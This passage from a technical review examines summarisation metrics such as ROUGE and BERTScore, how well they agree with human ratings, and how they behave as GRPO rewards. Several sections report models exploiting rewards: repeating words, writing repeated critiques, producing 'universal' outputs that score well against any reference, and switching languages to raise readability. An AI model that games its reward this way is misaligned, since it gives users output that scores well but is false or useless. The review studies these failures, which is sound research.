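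In a separate comparison of three systems that copy sentences, human ratings ranked the systems in the reverse order of their ROUGE scores. The system with the highest ROUGE score had the lowest average rating, 1.66, and the other two had 2.27 and 2.52. The top ROUGE system's summaries were about ten tokens longer, which may have raised its score.

### Experts' ratings of four qualities

Crowdworkers' ratings may be a poor standard. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers and three experts rate 16 neural models' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The two groups' ratings had a correlation close to zero. When a factually correct summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera", the experts marked it down for fluency, while the crowdworkers also gave it a low mark for factual consistency. The ratings that Böhm and colleagues used may be similarly noisy,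 which would lower every score's correlation with them. But they can't be all noise, since the learned reward predicted them much better than ROUGE did.

The experts rated coherence (how well the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports the facts), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content). Fabbri and colleagues measured system-level agreement with Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

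$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of models that the score and the experts put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 that they agree on half. Each summary had 11 references.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
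| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

BERTScore F1 is no better than ROUGE-1 here. It is ahead on relevance, by a margin equivalent to ordering about one more pair of models as the human judges did, and behind on the other three qualities. On consistency it is little better than chance. It beats ROUGE-L, the version that Paulus et al., Li et al. and Parnell et al. used as a reward, on every quality except consistency and fluency.

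In the earlier Gigaword result, training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore mainly by lowering its precision. On every quality that experts rated in *SummEval*, BERTScore precision agreed with their ratings less than recall did. The drop in F1 on Gigaword is therefore weaker evidence of lower quality than its size suggests, though Gigaword's one-sentence summaries may behave differently.

The high correlations with consistency also need careful interpretation. The average length of the passages a model copied from the article had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, although this measure ignores the reference summaries. Most models of the time copied heavily, and copied text is usually accurate, so a score that rises with copying can correlate with ratings of accuracy without measuring it. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns about confounding factors of this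 kind.

BERTScore looks better at summary level. *References Matter* used the same expert ratings and found that, of the scores tested, BERTScore had the highest correlation with them for every quality except consistency, though all the correlations were weak.

### Should a good summary resemble the reference?

Bhandari and colleagues collected a different kind of human judgement, which ROUGE tracked better than BERTScore did. They broke each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average, and asked crowdworkers which of them a reader could infer from a model's summary. For example, one reference about a Bayern Munich match had 13 facts, and the BART model's summary conveyed seven. The test covered 25 models and 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

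For models that write their own text, ROUGE-2 agreed with this rating significantly better at system level than BERTScore or any of the other scores. ROUGE also did best at summary level, which compares summaries of the same article. But on a news collection from 2009, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all had negative correlations at summary level. The two levels could also give very different results on the same data. For models that copy sentences, MoverScore, another embedding-based score, had a correlation of 0.05 at system level and 0.74 at summary level.

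The fact-based rating measures how much of the reference's content a summary conveys, whereas Böhm and colleagues' raters judged overall quality. Adding a false statement to a summary would not lower its fact-based rating. This may be one reason why ROUGE tracked the fact-based rating so much better than it tracked the judgements of Böhm and colleagues' raters.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) collected human ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries under several different sets of instructions. When raters compared summaries with the reference, BERTScore F1 correlated with their ratings at τ = 0.78 at system level and 0.40 at summary level. In two other set-ups, where raters did not use the reference, the correlations were −0.09 and −0.18 at system level and about zero at summary level. So BERTScore measured similarity to the reference fairly well, but in this test that similarity had little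 to do with what people liked when they judged a summary without the reference.

Poor references may be the reason. The experts in *SummEval*, like Stiennon and colleagues' raters, rated the CNN/Daily Mail references below the first three sentences of the article, by 0.9 points out of 5 for coherence and 0.4 for relevance. A model may therefore be improving when its summaries become less similar to these references.

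Other references are much better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references from five other datasets with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People ranked the reference higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. They found the references more informative and faithful, although GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. It is therefore more worrying when summaries become less similar to references like these.

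Studies are also harder to compare because researchers compute ROUGE differently. Böhm and colleagues used F1 after stemming the words and removing common ones such as "the", because this raised the correlations. Bhandari and colleagues used recall. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications and found that papers routinely leave out the settings needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores, and that many used software that calculates ROUGE incorrectly.

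### Summaries by newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that predate today's language models. *References Matter* also tested summaries by four large language models on GUMSum, and found that the scores generally correlated less with human ratings than on *SummEval*. The paper links this to earlier research showing that automatic scores match human judgement less closely as summaries improve.

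In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), a contest in summarising meetings, BERTScore and ROUGE-1 had a correlation of about 0.89 with each other. Such similar scores add little to one another, so BERTScore is not an independent check on ROUGE. ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings was only 0.3, and BERTScore's was lower. The organisers had hoped to use a GPT-based judge as the official score, but it did worse still, at 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance. (The human ratings date from 2023, so they don't cover the newest systems.)

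In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic scores and language-model judges on more than 1,500 summaries from seven datasets. The source texts ranged from short news stories to legal and scientific documents of up to 27,000 words. Overlap scores such as ROUGE correlated weakly or negatively with human ratings, while language-model judges matched those ratings substantially better, especially on linguistic quality. The study focuses on evaluation without reference summaries, so its results may not apply to a reward that uses them.

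Absolute BERTScores can also look low for summaries that seem good. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), summaries by GPT-4o had a BERTScore F1 of only 0.41 against the 11 references in *SummEval*, with precision of 0.34 and recall of 0.59. GPT-4o itself rated them above 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency. Such self-ratings are weak evidence, and the low precision may simply reflect longer summaries. But the paper cites earlier findings that BERTScore underrates summaries that paraphrase heavily.

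Small differences in score are even harder to interpret. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that, among pairs of models whose scores differed by the small amounts typical of published comparisons, the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to zero. Many of the gains from training on ROUGE are about as small as these differences.

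### Why BERTScore can miss a wrong word

BERT learns to represent a word from the contexts in which it appears, and words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. A company can cut or add 500 jobs, so the embeddings of "cut" and "added" are likely to be quite similar. In the earlier example, the reference is "the company cut 500 jobs". The false summary "the company added 500 jobs" repeats four of its five words, while the true summary "the firm laid off 500 workers" repeats two.

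With the made-up values used earlier, 0.95 for a repeated word and 0.85 for a synonym, the false summary's F1 is (4 × 0.95 + *a*)/5, where *a* is the similarity between "cut" and "added". The true summary's F1 is 0.887 if "laid" and "off" each count as a synonym of "cut", so the false summary scores higher whenever *a* is above about 0.63. The earlier example gave 0.60 to a word with no real counterpart, and *a* would need to be only slightly higher than that.

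A wrong word barely lowers the BERTScore of a longer summary. If one word in 50 matches at 0.75 instead of 0.95, precision falls by only 0.004. A wrong number or a missing "not" could lower the score just as little. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, cite earlier findings that BERT can be insensitive to negation, represents numbers imprecisely and has a limited ability to recognise opposites. They did not test each weakness separately in BERTScore, but they did test whether shared words can hide errors.

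The test used German sentences translated into English. Each sentence had a faulty machine translation, a version of it corrected by an editor, and an independent human translation. BERTScore passed if it scored the correct candidate above the faulty one. When the reference was the independent translation, BERTScore passed 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of error. When the reference was the edited version, which shared much of its wording with the faulty translation, BERTScore passed only 44% to 50% of the time for most errors. BLEU passed less than 13% of the time.

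The second set-up is more relevant to a model trained on ROUGE, because such training rewards text that reuses the reference's words, even when that text is false. Reinforcement learning also requires comparing several outputs from one system, and Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be less suitable for this than for comparing very different systems.

There is also no fixed BERTScore that shows two texts mean the same thing. In the same translation data, pairs of correct translations averaged 0.587 when the machine's version had contained errors, while pairs of correct translations in another dataset averaged 0.815. Hanna and Bojar also tested sentences from learners' essays. Those with five grammatical errors left in averaged 0.812, only 0.009 below the same sentences with every error corrected. These figures use the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues recommend, and raw scores would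 be even closer together.

BERTScore's agreement with human ratings also depends on the network it uses. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, replacing RoBERTa with a related network, DeBERTa, raised BERTScore F1's system-level τ from 0.49 to 0.58 for one kind of human rating and left it at 0.78 for another.

### What a fall in BERTScore can establish

Li and colleagues' ROUGE-L reward lowered BERTScore by 4.3 points on Gigaword, which very probably means the summaries became less similar to the references. The fall is an average over many summaries, so errors in individual scores should largely cancel out, and it is far larger than the differences chance usually produces. BERTScore's correlation with reference-based ratings (τ = 0.78) also suggests that a large fall reflects a real loss of similarity. However, that correlation was measured on news summaries by other models, and nobody has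 checked that BERTScore is equally reliable for models trained on ROUGE.

A fall in BERTScore F1 cannot show that the summaries became less accurate, because the metric had almost no relation to experts' ratings of consistency. It also cannot show that readers would like the summaries less, because choosing better details than those in a poor reference would also lower the score.

Bhandari and colleagues' method tests more directly whether meaning was lost. If people can infer fewer of the reference's facts from the summaries after the model is trained on ROUGE, the summaries convey less of the reference's meaning, whatever words they use. Finding false statements that the model has added also requires comparing the summaries with the article.

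## Does rewarding embedding similarity solve the problem?

A BERTScore reward may still be higher for a false near-copy of the reference than for a true paraphrase. The table below rescores the four summaries of the job losses against the reference "the company cut 500 jobs", using the same made-up similarities as before: 0.95 for a repeated word, 0.85 for a synonym and 0.60 for a word with no counterpart. "Cut" and "added" get 0.75, assuming the network places opposites fairly close together.

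| Sample | True? | BERTScore F1 | Advantage (BERTScore) | Advantage (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the firm laid off 500 workers | yes | 0.887 | −1.42 | −0.93 |
| B: the company added 500 jobs | no | 0.910 | +0.76 | +0.81 |
| C: 500 jobs were cut by the company | yes | 0.897 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| D: the company cut jobs | yes | 0.914 | +1.10 | +1.17 |

With these values, GRPO would still make the false sentence more likely and both accurate paraphrases less likely. C does better than under ROUGE-L because BERTScore can match words in any order. The four BERTScores span less than 0.03, compared with 0.56 for ROUGE-L, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about as large as under ROUGE-L. The outcome depends on how similar the network's embeddings of "cut" and "added" are. If their similarity were below about 0.69, C would outscore B.

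### Matching words, comparing whole texts and predicting ratings

BERTScore's word-by-word matching is only one kind of embedding reward. A bi-encoder turns each whole text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It can detect a paraphrase whose words don't match the original's one for one, but a single vector may lose a name or a number. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, so it can compare their details, and outputs a similarity score directly.

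A scorer can also learn from quality ratings. PrefBERT, a network with 150 million parameters, takes the reference and the model's answer as one input, turns them into a vector **h** and predicts a rating:

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **w** and *b* are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the rating, which is rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. If raters marked down badly organised answers, PrefBERT can learn to do so too, even when an answer closely resembles the reference. It can also learn the raters' biases.

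### Four rewards for the same models

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduced PrefBERT, a reward model trained on 19,000 rated answers, and compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-Llama-3B, a general reward model that needs no reference. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with separate runs for each reward and four sampled answers per prompt.

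The models wrote long-form answers, not summaries. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from ELI5 (Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations), Alpaca (instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model) and LongForm (instructions written to fit existing documents). GPT-4 rated answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 of those prompts, without seeing which model wrote each answer.

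| Training | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B | GPT-4's rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

BERTScore was not clearly better than ROUGE-L as a reward. In GPT-4's evaluations, BERTScore did better with the larger model and ROUGE-L with the smaller one, while people rated ROUGE-L slightly higher. Those GPT-4 evaluations also showed that both rewards made both models worse than before training. The largest drop was on ELI5, where training the 1.5B model on BERTScore reduced the share of its answers that scored at least 4 from 49.2% to 0.9%.

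Human raters scored both models slightly above the untrained one, but the differences are too small to rely on. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 0.2 between two averages over 150 prompts, and PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is only 0.05.

PrefBERT's overall human rating also cannot be 3.36, because its ratings on the three datasets were all higher, at 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. Simple averages across the datasets would be 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the untrained model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.18 for BERTScore. On those figures, people would agree with GPT-4 that both similarity rewards made answers slightly worse. The sample may also have been smaller than 150. The overall shares of answers rated at least 4 include 37.80%, 41.46% and 13.41%, which match 31, 34 and 11 out of 82 but no whole number out of 150.

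PrefBERT's lead is clearer in the share of answers that people rated at least 4, at 51% compared with about 41% for BERTScore and 42% for ROUGE-L. Formatting may explain part of this lead. About 81% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers used Markdown features such as headings or lists, compared with 24% for the BERTScore-trained model, and raters often remarked that such answers were easier to read. A one-paragraph summary leaves less room for formatting to help.

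The results for the general reward model suggest that GPT-4's ratings may favour long answers. By step 60, the 3B model trained with this reward was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest average rating of any trained model's, but people rated them well below the untrained model's. The model trained with PrefBERT also wrote longer answers than the one trained with BERTScore, so GPT-4's ratings may overstate the gap between those two.

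### Why did the similarity rewards help so little?

During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only about 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by about 0.25. The researchers suggest that this weak signal could explain why the trained models gave vague answers. For example, when asked to categorise several AI technologies, the models often just defined each one.

The BERTScore figure is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. If the score was rescaled with a baseline of 0.80, as in the earlier example, the raw score rose by only 0.05. Either way, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a narrow spread does not weaken its updates.

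Poor references may be another reason. The researchers note that ELI5 contains casual answers, many of which may be low-quality or wrong. The 1.5B model's GPT-4 rating on ELI5 fell from 3.61 to 2.18 with supervised training on the references, and to 2.34 with the BERTScore reward. Both methods train the model to resemble the references, so both should make its answers worse if the references are bad. PrefBERT used the same references but raised the rating to 4.10, perhaps because it had learned to predict quality and not just resemblance.

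### Similarity rewards for Turkish summaries

Beken Fikri, Oflazer and Yanıkoğlu (2023) tested whole-text similarity directly in *Abstractive summarization with deep reinforcement learning using semantic similarity rewards*. They worked on Turkish, where word endings make exact matching especially unreliable. "Büyükelçiliği aramak istiyorum" and "Büyükelçiliğe telefon etmek istiyorum" both mean "I want to call the embassy", but "embassy" has a different ending in each. Only the last word matches, so their ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.29.

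The researchers built a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder from BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT. They first trained each on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, then on pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Some of these rated pairs differ in one important word. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" and "A girl is playing a guitar" are rated only 2.8. Training on such pairs might make a scorer penalise a wrong word that would have little effect on BERTScore.

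On 50 machine-written summaries, the cross-encoder's scores correlated at 0.54 with people's average ratings and the bi-encoder's at 0.49, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore and 0.35 for ROUGE-L. The cross-encoder also did best on consistency with the article, at 0.40 compared with 0.25 for BERTScore.

Beken Fikri and colleagues then used the new scores as rewards. They gave mT5, a multilingual pretrained model, 15 passes of supervised training on about 249,000 news articles, followed by one more pass with or without a reward. The runs with a reward used self-critical training and a mixed loss that gave the reward a weight of 0.95. Five people rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency and fluency, without seeing the references. In the table below, the human ratings are averages over these three qualities, and the similarity scores come from the encoder named in the first column.

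| Encoder | Reward in the extra pass | Similarity | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | none | 66.39 | 32.19 | 75.88 | 3.06 |
| | ROUGE-L | 66.47 | 32.20 | 75.77 | 2.99 |
| | bi-encoder | 66.68 | 32.22 | 75.76 | 3.21 |
| Cross-encoder | none | 59.23 | 32.28 | 75.93 | 3.06 |
| | ROUGE-L | 59.07 | 32.20 | 75.71 | 3.26 |
| | cross-encoder | 59.29 | 32.21 | 75.79 | 3.29 |

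People preferred summaries from the models trained on similarity in both comparisons, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used only 25 articles, chosen from those the models had summarised differently, so the results probably overstate the difference across all articles. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The effect of the ROUGE-L reward also varied, lowering the rating by 0.07 in one comparison and raising it by 0.20 in the other, a difference of 0.27 that is larger than the bi-encoder reward's advantage over ROUGE-L.

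The automatic scores barely changed. Even the score used as the reward was at most 0.3 points out of 100 higher than with supervised training alone, so a single pass may have been too short to show the benefits or risks of this reward.

Across all 50 articles, the similarity rewards had their largest advantage over supervised training in consistency, at 3.47 compared with 3.18, but errors remained. One article describes a robbery in Tbilisi, which the reference correctly places in Georgia. The model trained on the cross-encoder called Tbilisi the capital of Italy, and the ROUGE-L model placed it in Antalya, in Turkey. Their cross-encoder scores were 72.70 and 72.69. The supervised model, which scored 65.10, also put Tbilisi in Italy and said police had detained three people, when the article mentions one suspect. The reward separated the summaries by how much of the story they told, but the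 highest score still went to a summary with the wrong country.

In the earlier English experiment by Li and colleagues, workers preferred models trained on BERTScore. This gives some further support to rewarding similarity, though repetition complicated the comparison.

### Agreement in content with less shared wording

A study of question answering shows more clearly what changes when BERTScore replaces an overlap score. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train models that look up documents before they answer. The aim was to make a model give the same information when people ask the same question in different words. For each question, the researchers generated *n* paraphrases and sampled *g* answers to each. The reward for the *j*th answer to paraphrase *i* was its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

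$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \ne i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the answer and "sim" can be any similarity score. In practice, the researchers estimated this average from a random subset of the other answers. No reference answer enters the formula. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, once with BLEU as the similarity score and once with BERTScore. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers agreed in content and whether they were correct.

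| Reward | Shared wording (BLEU) | Agreement in content | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 53.2% | 61.0% |
| BLEU | 22.8% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| BERTScore | 18.5% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

Rewarding BERTScore gave about the same agreement in content as rewarding BLEU, with less shared wording. In principle, an embedding reward should reduce shared wording because it puts less pressure on the model to use one particular phrasing. It also raised GPU power draw by 37%, because every comparison requires a pass through a neural network.

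In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the model for its BLEU score against the reference answers, which is closer to training a summariser on ROUGE. ROUGE rose from 26.9 to 37.4, while judged accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. They compared BLEU with BERTScore only as measures of agreement among the model's own answers, so it is unknown whether BERTScore would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

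### When better content lowers BERTScore

In another task, BERTScore and content preservation moved in opposite directions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from an activation, a vector of numbers that another language model computes while processing the text. Like a summary, the reconstruction should preserve the original's meaning, but it doesn't need to be shorter.

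The method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of outputs. For each text, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions and used a reward to choose a preferred one, $z^+$, and a rejected one, $z^-$. Training then minimised

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

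which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen starting model. Separate runs chose the pairs by BERTScore or by question answering. For question answering, a language model answered a question about the original text using only the reconstruction, and then graded the answer against the original. "Gist" questions asked for the main idea, and "detail" questions asked for something more specific.

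| Reward used to choose pairs | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore slightly reduced the content preserved, by 0.007, but the drop could easily be noise, because the gain in gist in the paper's main set-up had a standard deviation of 0.010 across random seeds. BERTScore did not rise either, so the model failed to learn from the reward rather than exploiting it.

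The question-based rewards had much larger effects, raising both measures of content while BERTScore fell by 0.06 to 0.08. BERTScore can therefore fall substantially even when summaries preserve content better, which weakens the case for treating a fall as a reliable sign that summaries have got worse. However, some of the gain may be specific to the judge, since the same language model supplied the rewards and the final grades. The gist reward also lowered the score for recovering names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201, and raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from 0.8% to 3.1%.

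### Ways to exploit an embedding score

A model can exploit BERTScore's greedy matching by repeating words, because the repeats can all match the same word in the reference. If the embeddings of the other words stay fixed, an extra word cannot lower recall, and it raises precision whenever its best similarity to a reference word is above the current average. Adding a second "500" to the end of "the firm laid off 500 workers" raises the illustrative BERTScore from 0.887 to 0.891, but lowers ROUGE-1 from 0.364 to 0.333. With a real network, the repetition may lower BERTScore because the extra word changes the embeddings of the others, as happened in Li and colleagues' "euro euro" example, but it may not do so reliably.

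Models have also exploited other similarity rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. With F1 and longer training, it repeated identical critiques, and its final judgements got worse even as the similarity reward rose. The researchers then told the language model that scored similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

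A metric trained on human ratings can still be exploited. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) trained translation models directly on several automatic scores, including BLEURT, which learns from human ratings of translations, and BARTScore, which uses a text generator's probabilities. With some scores, training collapsed and produced poor translations that still scored highly. The researchers found "universal" translations for both BLEURT and BARTScore, which are single texts that scored well against any reference, even an unrelated one. A summariser that learned to produce such a text could earn a high reward without using the article.

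None of the experiments with BERTScore or whole-text similarity described here shows a collapse of that kind, but this is limited reassurance because the Turkish models and the activation model barely raised the scores they were trained on. Researchers still use BERTScore as a reward. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), for example, clips BERTScore F1 to between 0 and 1 and gives empty answers zero. Clipping doesn't stop a false or repetitive answer from scoring well within that range.

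A KL penalty can make exploitation less likely if researchers do not choose its strength by looking at the reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* notes that its similarity reward always rises as the penalty weakens, and recommends choosing the penalty by judged accuracy on separate examples. It also lists warning signs during training, such as answers that get shorter, a rapidly growing KL divergence, or wording that becomes more uniform while accuracy falls.

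## How are several rewards combined into one?

Every score discussed so far misses some kind of fault, so researchers often build a reward from several scores. The simplest multi-component reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from component *k* and $w_k$ is its weight. The usual components are:

| Component | Fault it targets | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
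| ROUGE | leaving out what the reference covers | marks down true paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | different wording counted as different meaning | may barely react to one wrong word |
| Entailment score | unsupported statements | can favour very short summaries |
| Length score | too many or too few words | ignores content |
| Repetition penalty | repeated phrases | ignores content |
| Judge model's score | poor fluency, coherence or choice of content | inherits the judge's biases |

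A length score is needed partly because of ROUGE. *Reinforced Abstractive Summarization with Adaptive Length Controlling* (2021) notes that rewarding ROUGE recall makes summaries longer and rewarding precision makes them shorter. F1 balances the two, but it cannot tell whether a summary exceeds a given limit. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* uses

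$$r_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

where *L* is the summary's length in tokens. A summary five times too long scores 0.02. One twice too long scores 0.37, and so does an empty one, so this formula is better at preventing long summaries than short ones.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*. Their summaries became very short when they rewarded ratings from UniEval, a judge model that scores coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. To counter this, they used a length score of $1/(1 + (x/16)^2)$, where *x* is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (document length divided by summary length) and the average for human summaries. With an average ratio of 12, copying the whole article would still score 0.68, since its ratio of 1 is only 11 below the average.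 A summary one-fortieth the article's length would score 0.25.

### Why the weights can mislead

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a component influences training only through differences between samples. If all the summaries in a group have the same semantic score, that score has no effect, whatever its weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general relation. With $z_{k,i}$ for sample *i*'s standardised score on component *k* (its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations), the advantage is

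$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}\, z_{k,i}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ is that of the weighted sum. A component's pull therefore depends on its weight times its spread.

The four summaries of the job losses show how much this matters. The semantic scores below are invented and assume a scorer that detects the false verb in B.

| Sample | ROUGE-L | Semantic score | Advantage: add, then standardise | Advantage: standardise, then add |
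|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the firm laid off 500 workers | 0.364 | 0.95 | −0.94 | −0.28 |
| B: the company added 500 jobs (false) | 0.800 | 0.90 | +0.73 | −0.71 |
| C: 500 jobs were cut by the company | 0.333 | 0.96 | −1.03 | +0.04 |
| D: the company cut jobs | 0.889 | 0.93 | +1.24 | +0.95 |

Adding the two scores with equal weights gives almost the same advantages as ROUGE-L alone, and training still reinforces the false sentence. In this group, ROUGE-L has a standard deviation of 0.250 and the semantic score only 0.023, so ROUGE-L has about eleven times as much influence on the combined advantage. The combined advantage has a correlation of −0.78 with the semantic score, so training would tend to lower the semantic score even though it has the same weight as ROUGE-L. B's advantage would turn negative only if the semantic score had more than 5.8 times ROUGE-L's weight, and this ratio would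 be different for another group of summaries.

Standardising the two scores before adding them gives them the same spread. Training now discourages the false sentence most strongly, and C, an accurate paraphrase, has an advantage close to zero. D omits the number but still ranks first, because it has the highest ROUGE-L and a semantic score only slightly below average.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a related result for large groups. When the scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two such scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. Dr. GRPO has the same bias towards scores that vary more, because leaving out the final division rescales the advantages in a group without changing the balance between scores.

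They also trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, rewarding translation quality (BLEURT) and ease of reading. The readability score varied more than BLEURT. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English.

Adjusting the weights may not restore the intended priorities if one component is much easier to improve. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On a set of competition problems, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Girgis and colleagues point out that changing one weight also changes σ, which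 alters the influence of every other component.

### Alternating between rewards

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, avoided adding scores altogether. They trained a summariser on one reward for a small batch of articles, then on another reward for the next batch, and so on. They used three rewards:

- ROUGE-L.
- A version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. A classifier trained on the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset estimates which words are important.
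- An entailment score, which estimates whether each sentence of the summary follows from the reference, then averages over the sentences.

Pasunuru and Bansal compared summaries with the reference instead of the article because their entailment classifier worked less well with the longer text. This comparison can penalise a true detail that the reference omits. Very short sentences also got misleadingly high entailment scores, so the researchers multiplied each score by the summary's length divided by the reference's length. This multiplier has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference has its score doubled.

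All the reinforcement-learning runs on CNN/Daily Mail also kept the supervised loss:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Importance-weighted ROUGE | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| Importance-weighted ROUGE and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

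Alternating ROUGE-L with entailment as the reward raised ROUGE-L by about 0.5 points over rewarding ROUGE-L alone. Adding entailment to the importance-weighted version changed both ROUGE scores by 0.1 points or less. The METEOR gains are larger, but METEOR gives extra weight to recall, so longer summaries may account for some of them.

The model in the last row also transferred better to DUC-2002, an older news collection, where its ROUGE-1 was 38.95, compared with 35.97 for the model trained on ROUGE-L. Human raters also compared its summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles with those of an earlier supervised model by other researchers. They found its summaries more relevant for 55 articles and the earlier model's for 34, with the rest tied. Because this comparison was with a supervised model, it does not show that two rewards worked better than one.

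Alternating between rewards also does not by itself correct for mismatched scales. Pasunuru and Bansal used self-critical training, which does not standardise rewards, so a score that varies little still produces small updates when it is the reward in use. Over many small steps, switching between two rewards has roughly the same effect as rewarding their average. Under GRPO, alternation would be closer to standardising each score separately, because GRPO divides by the spread of whichever score the batch uses.

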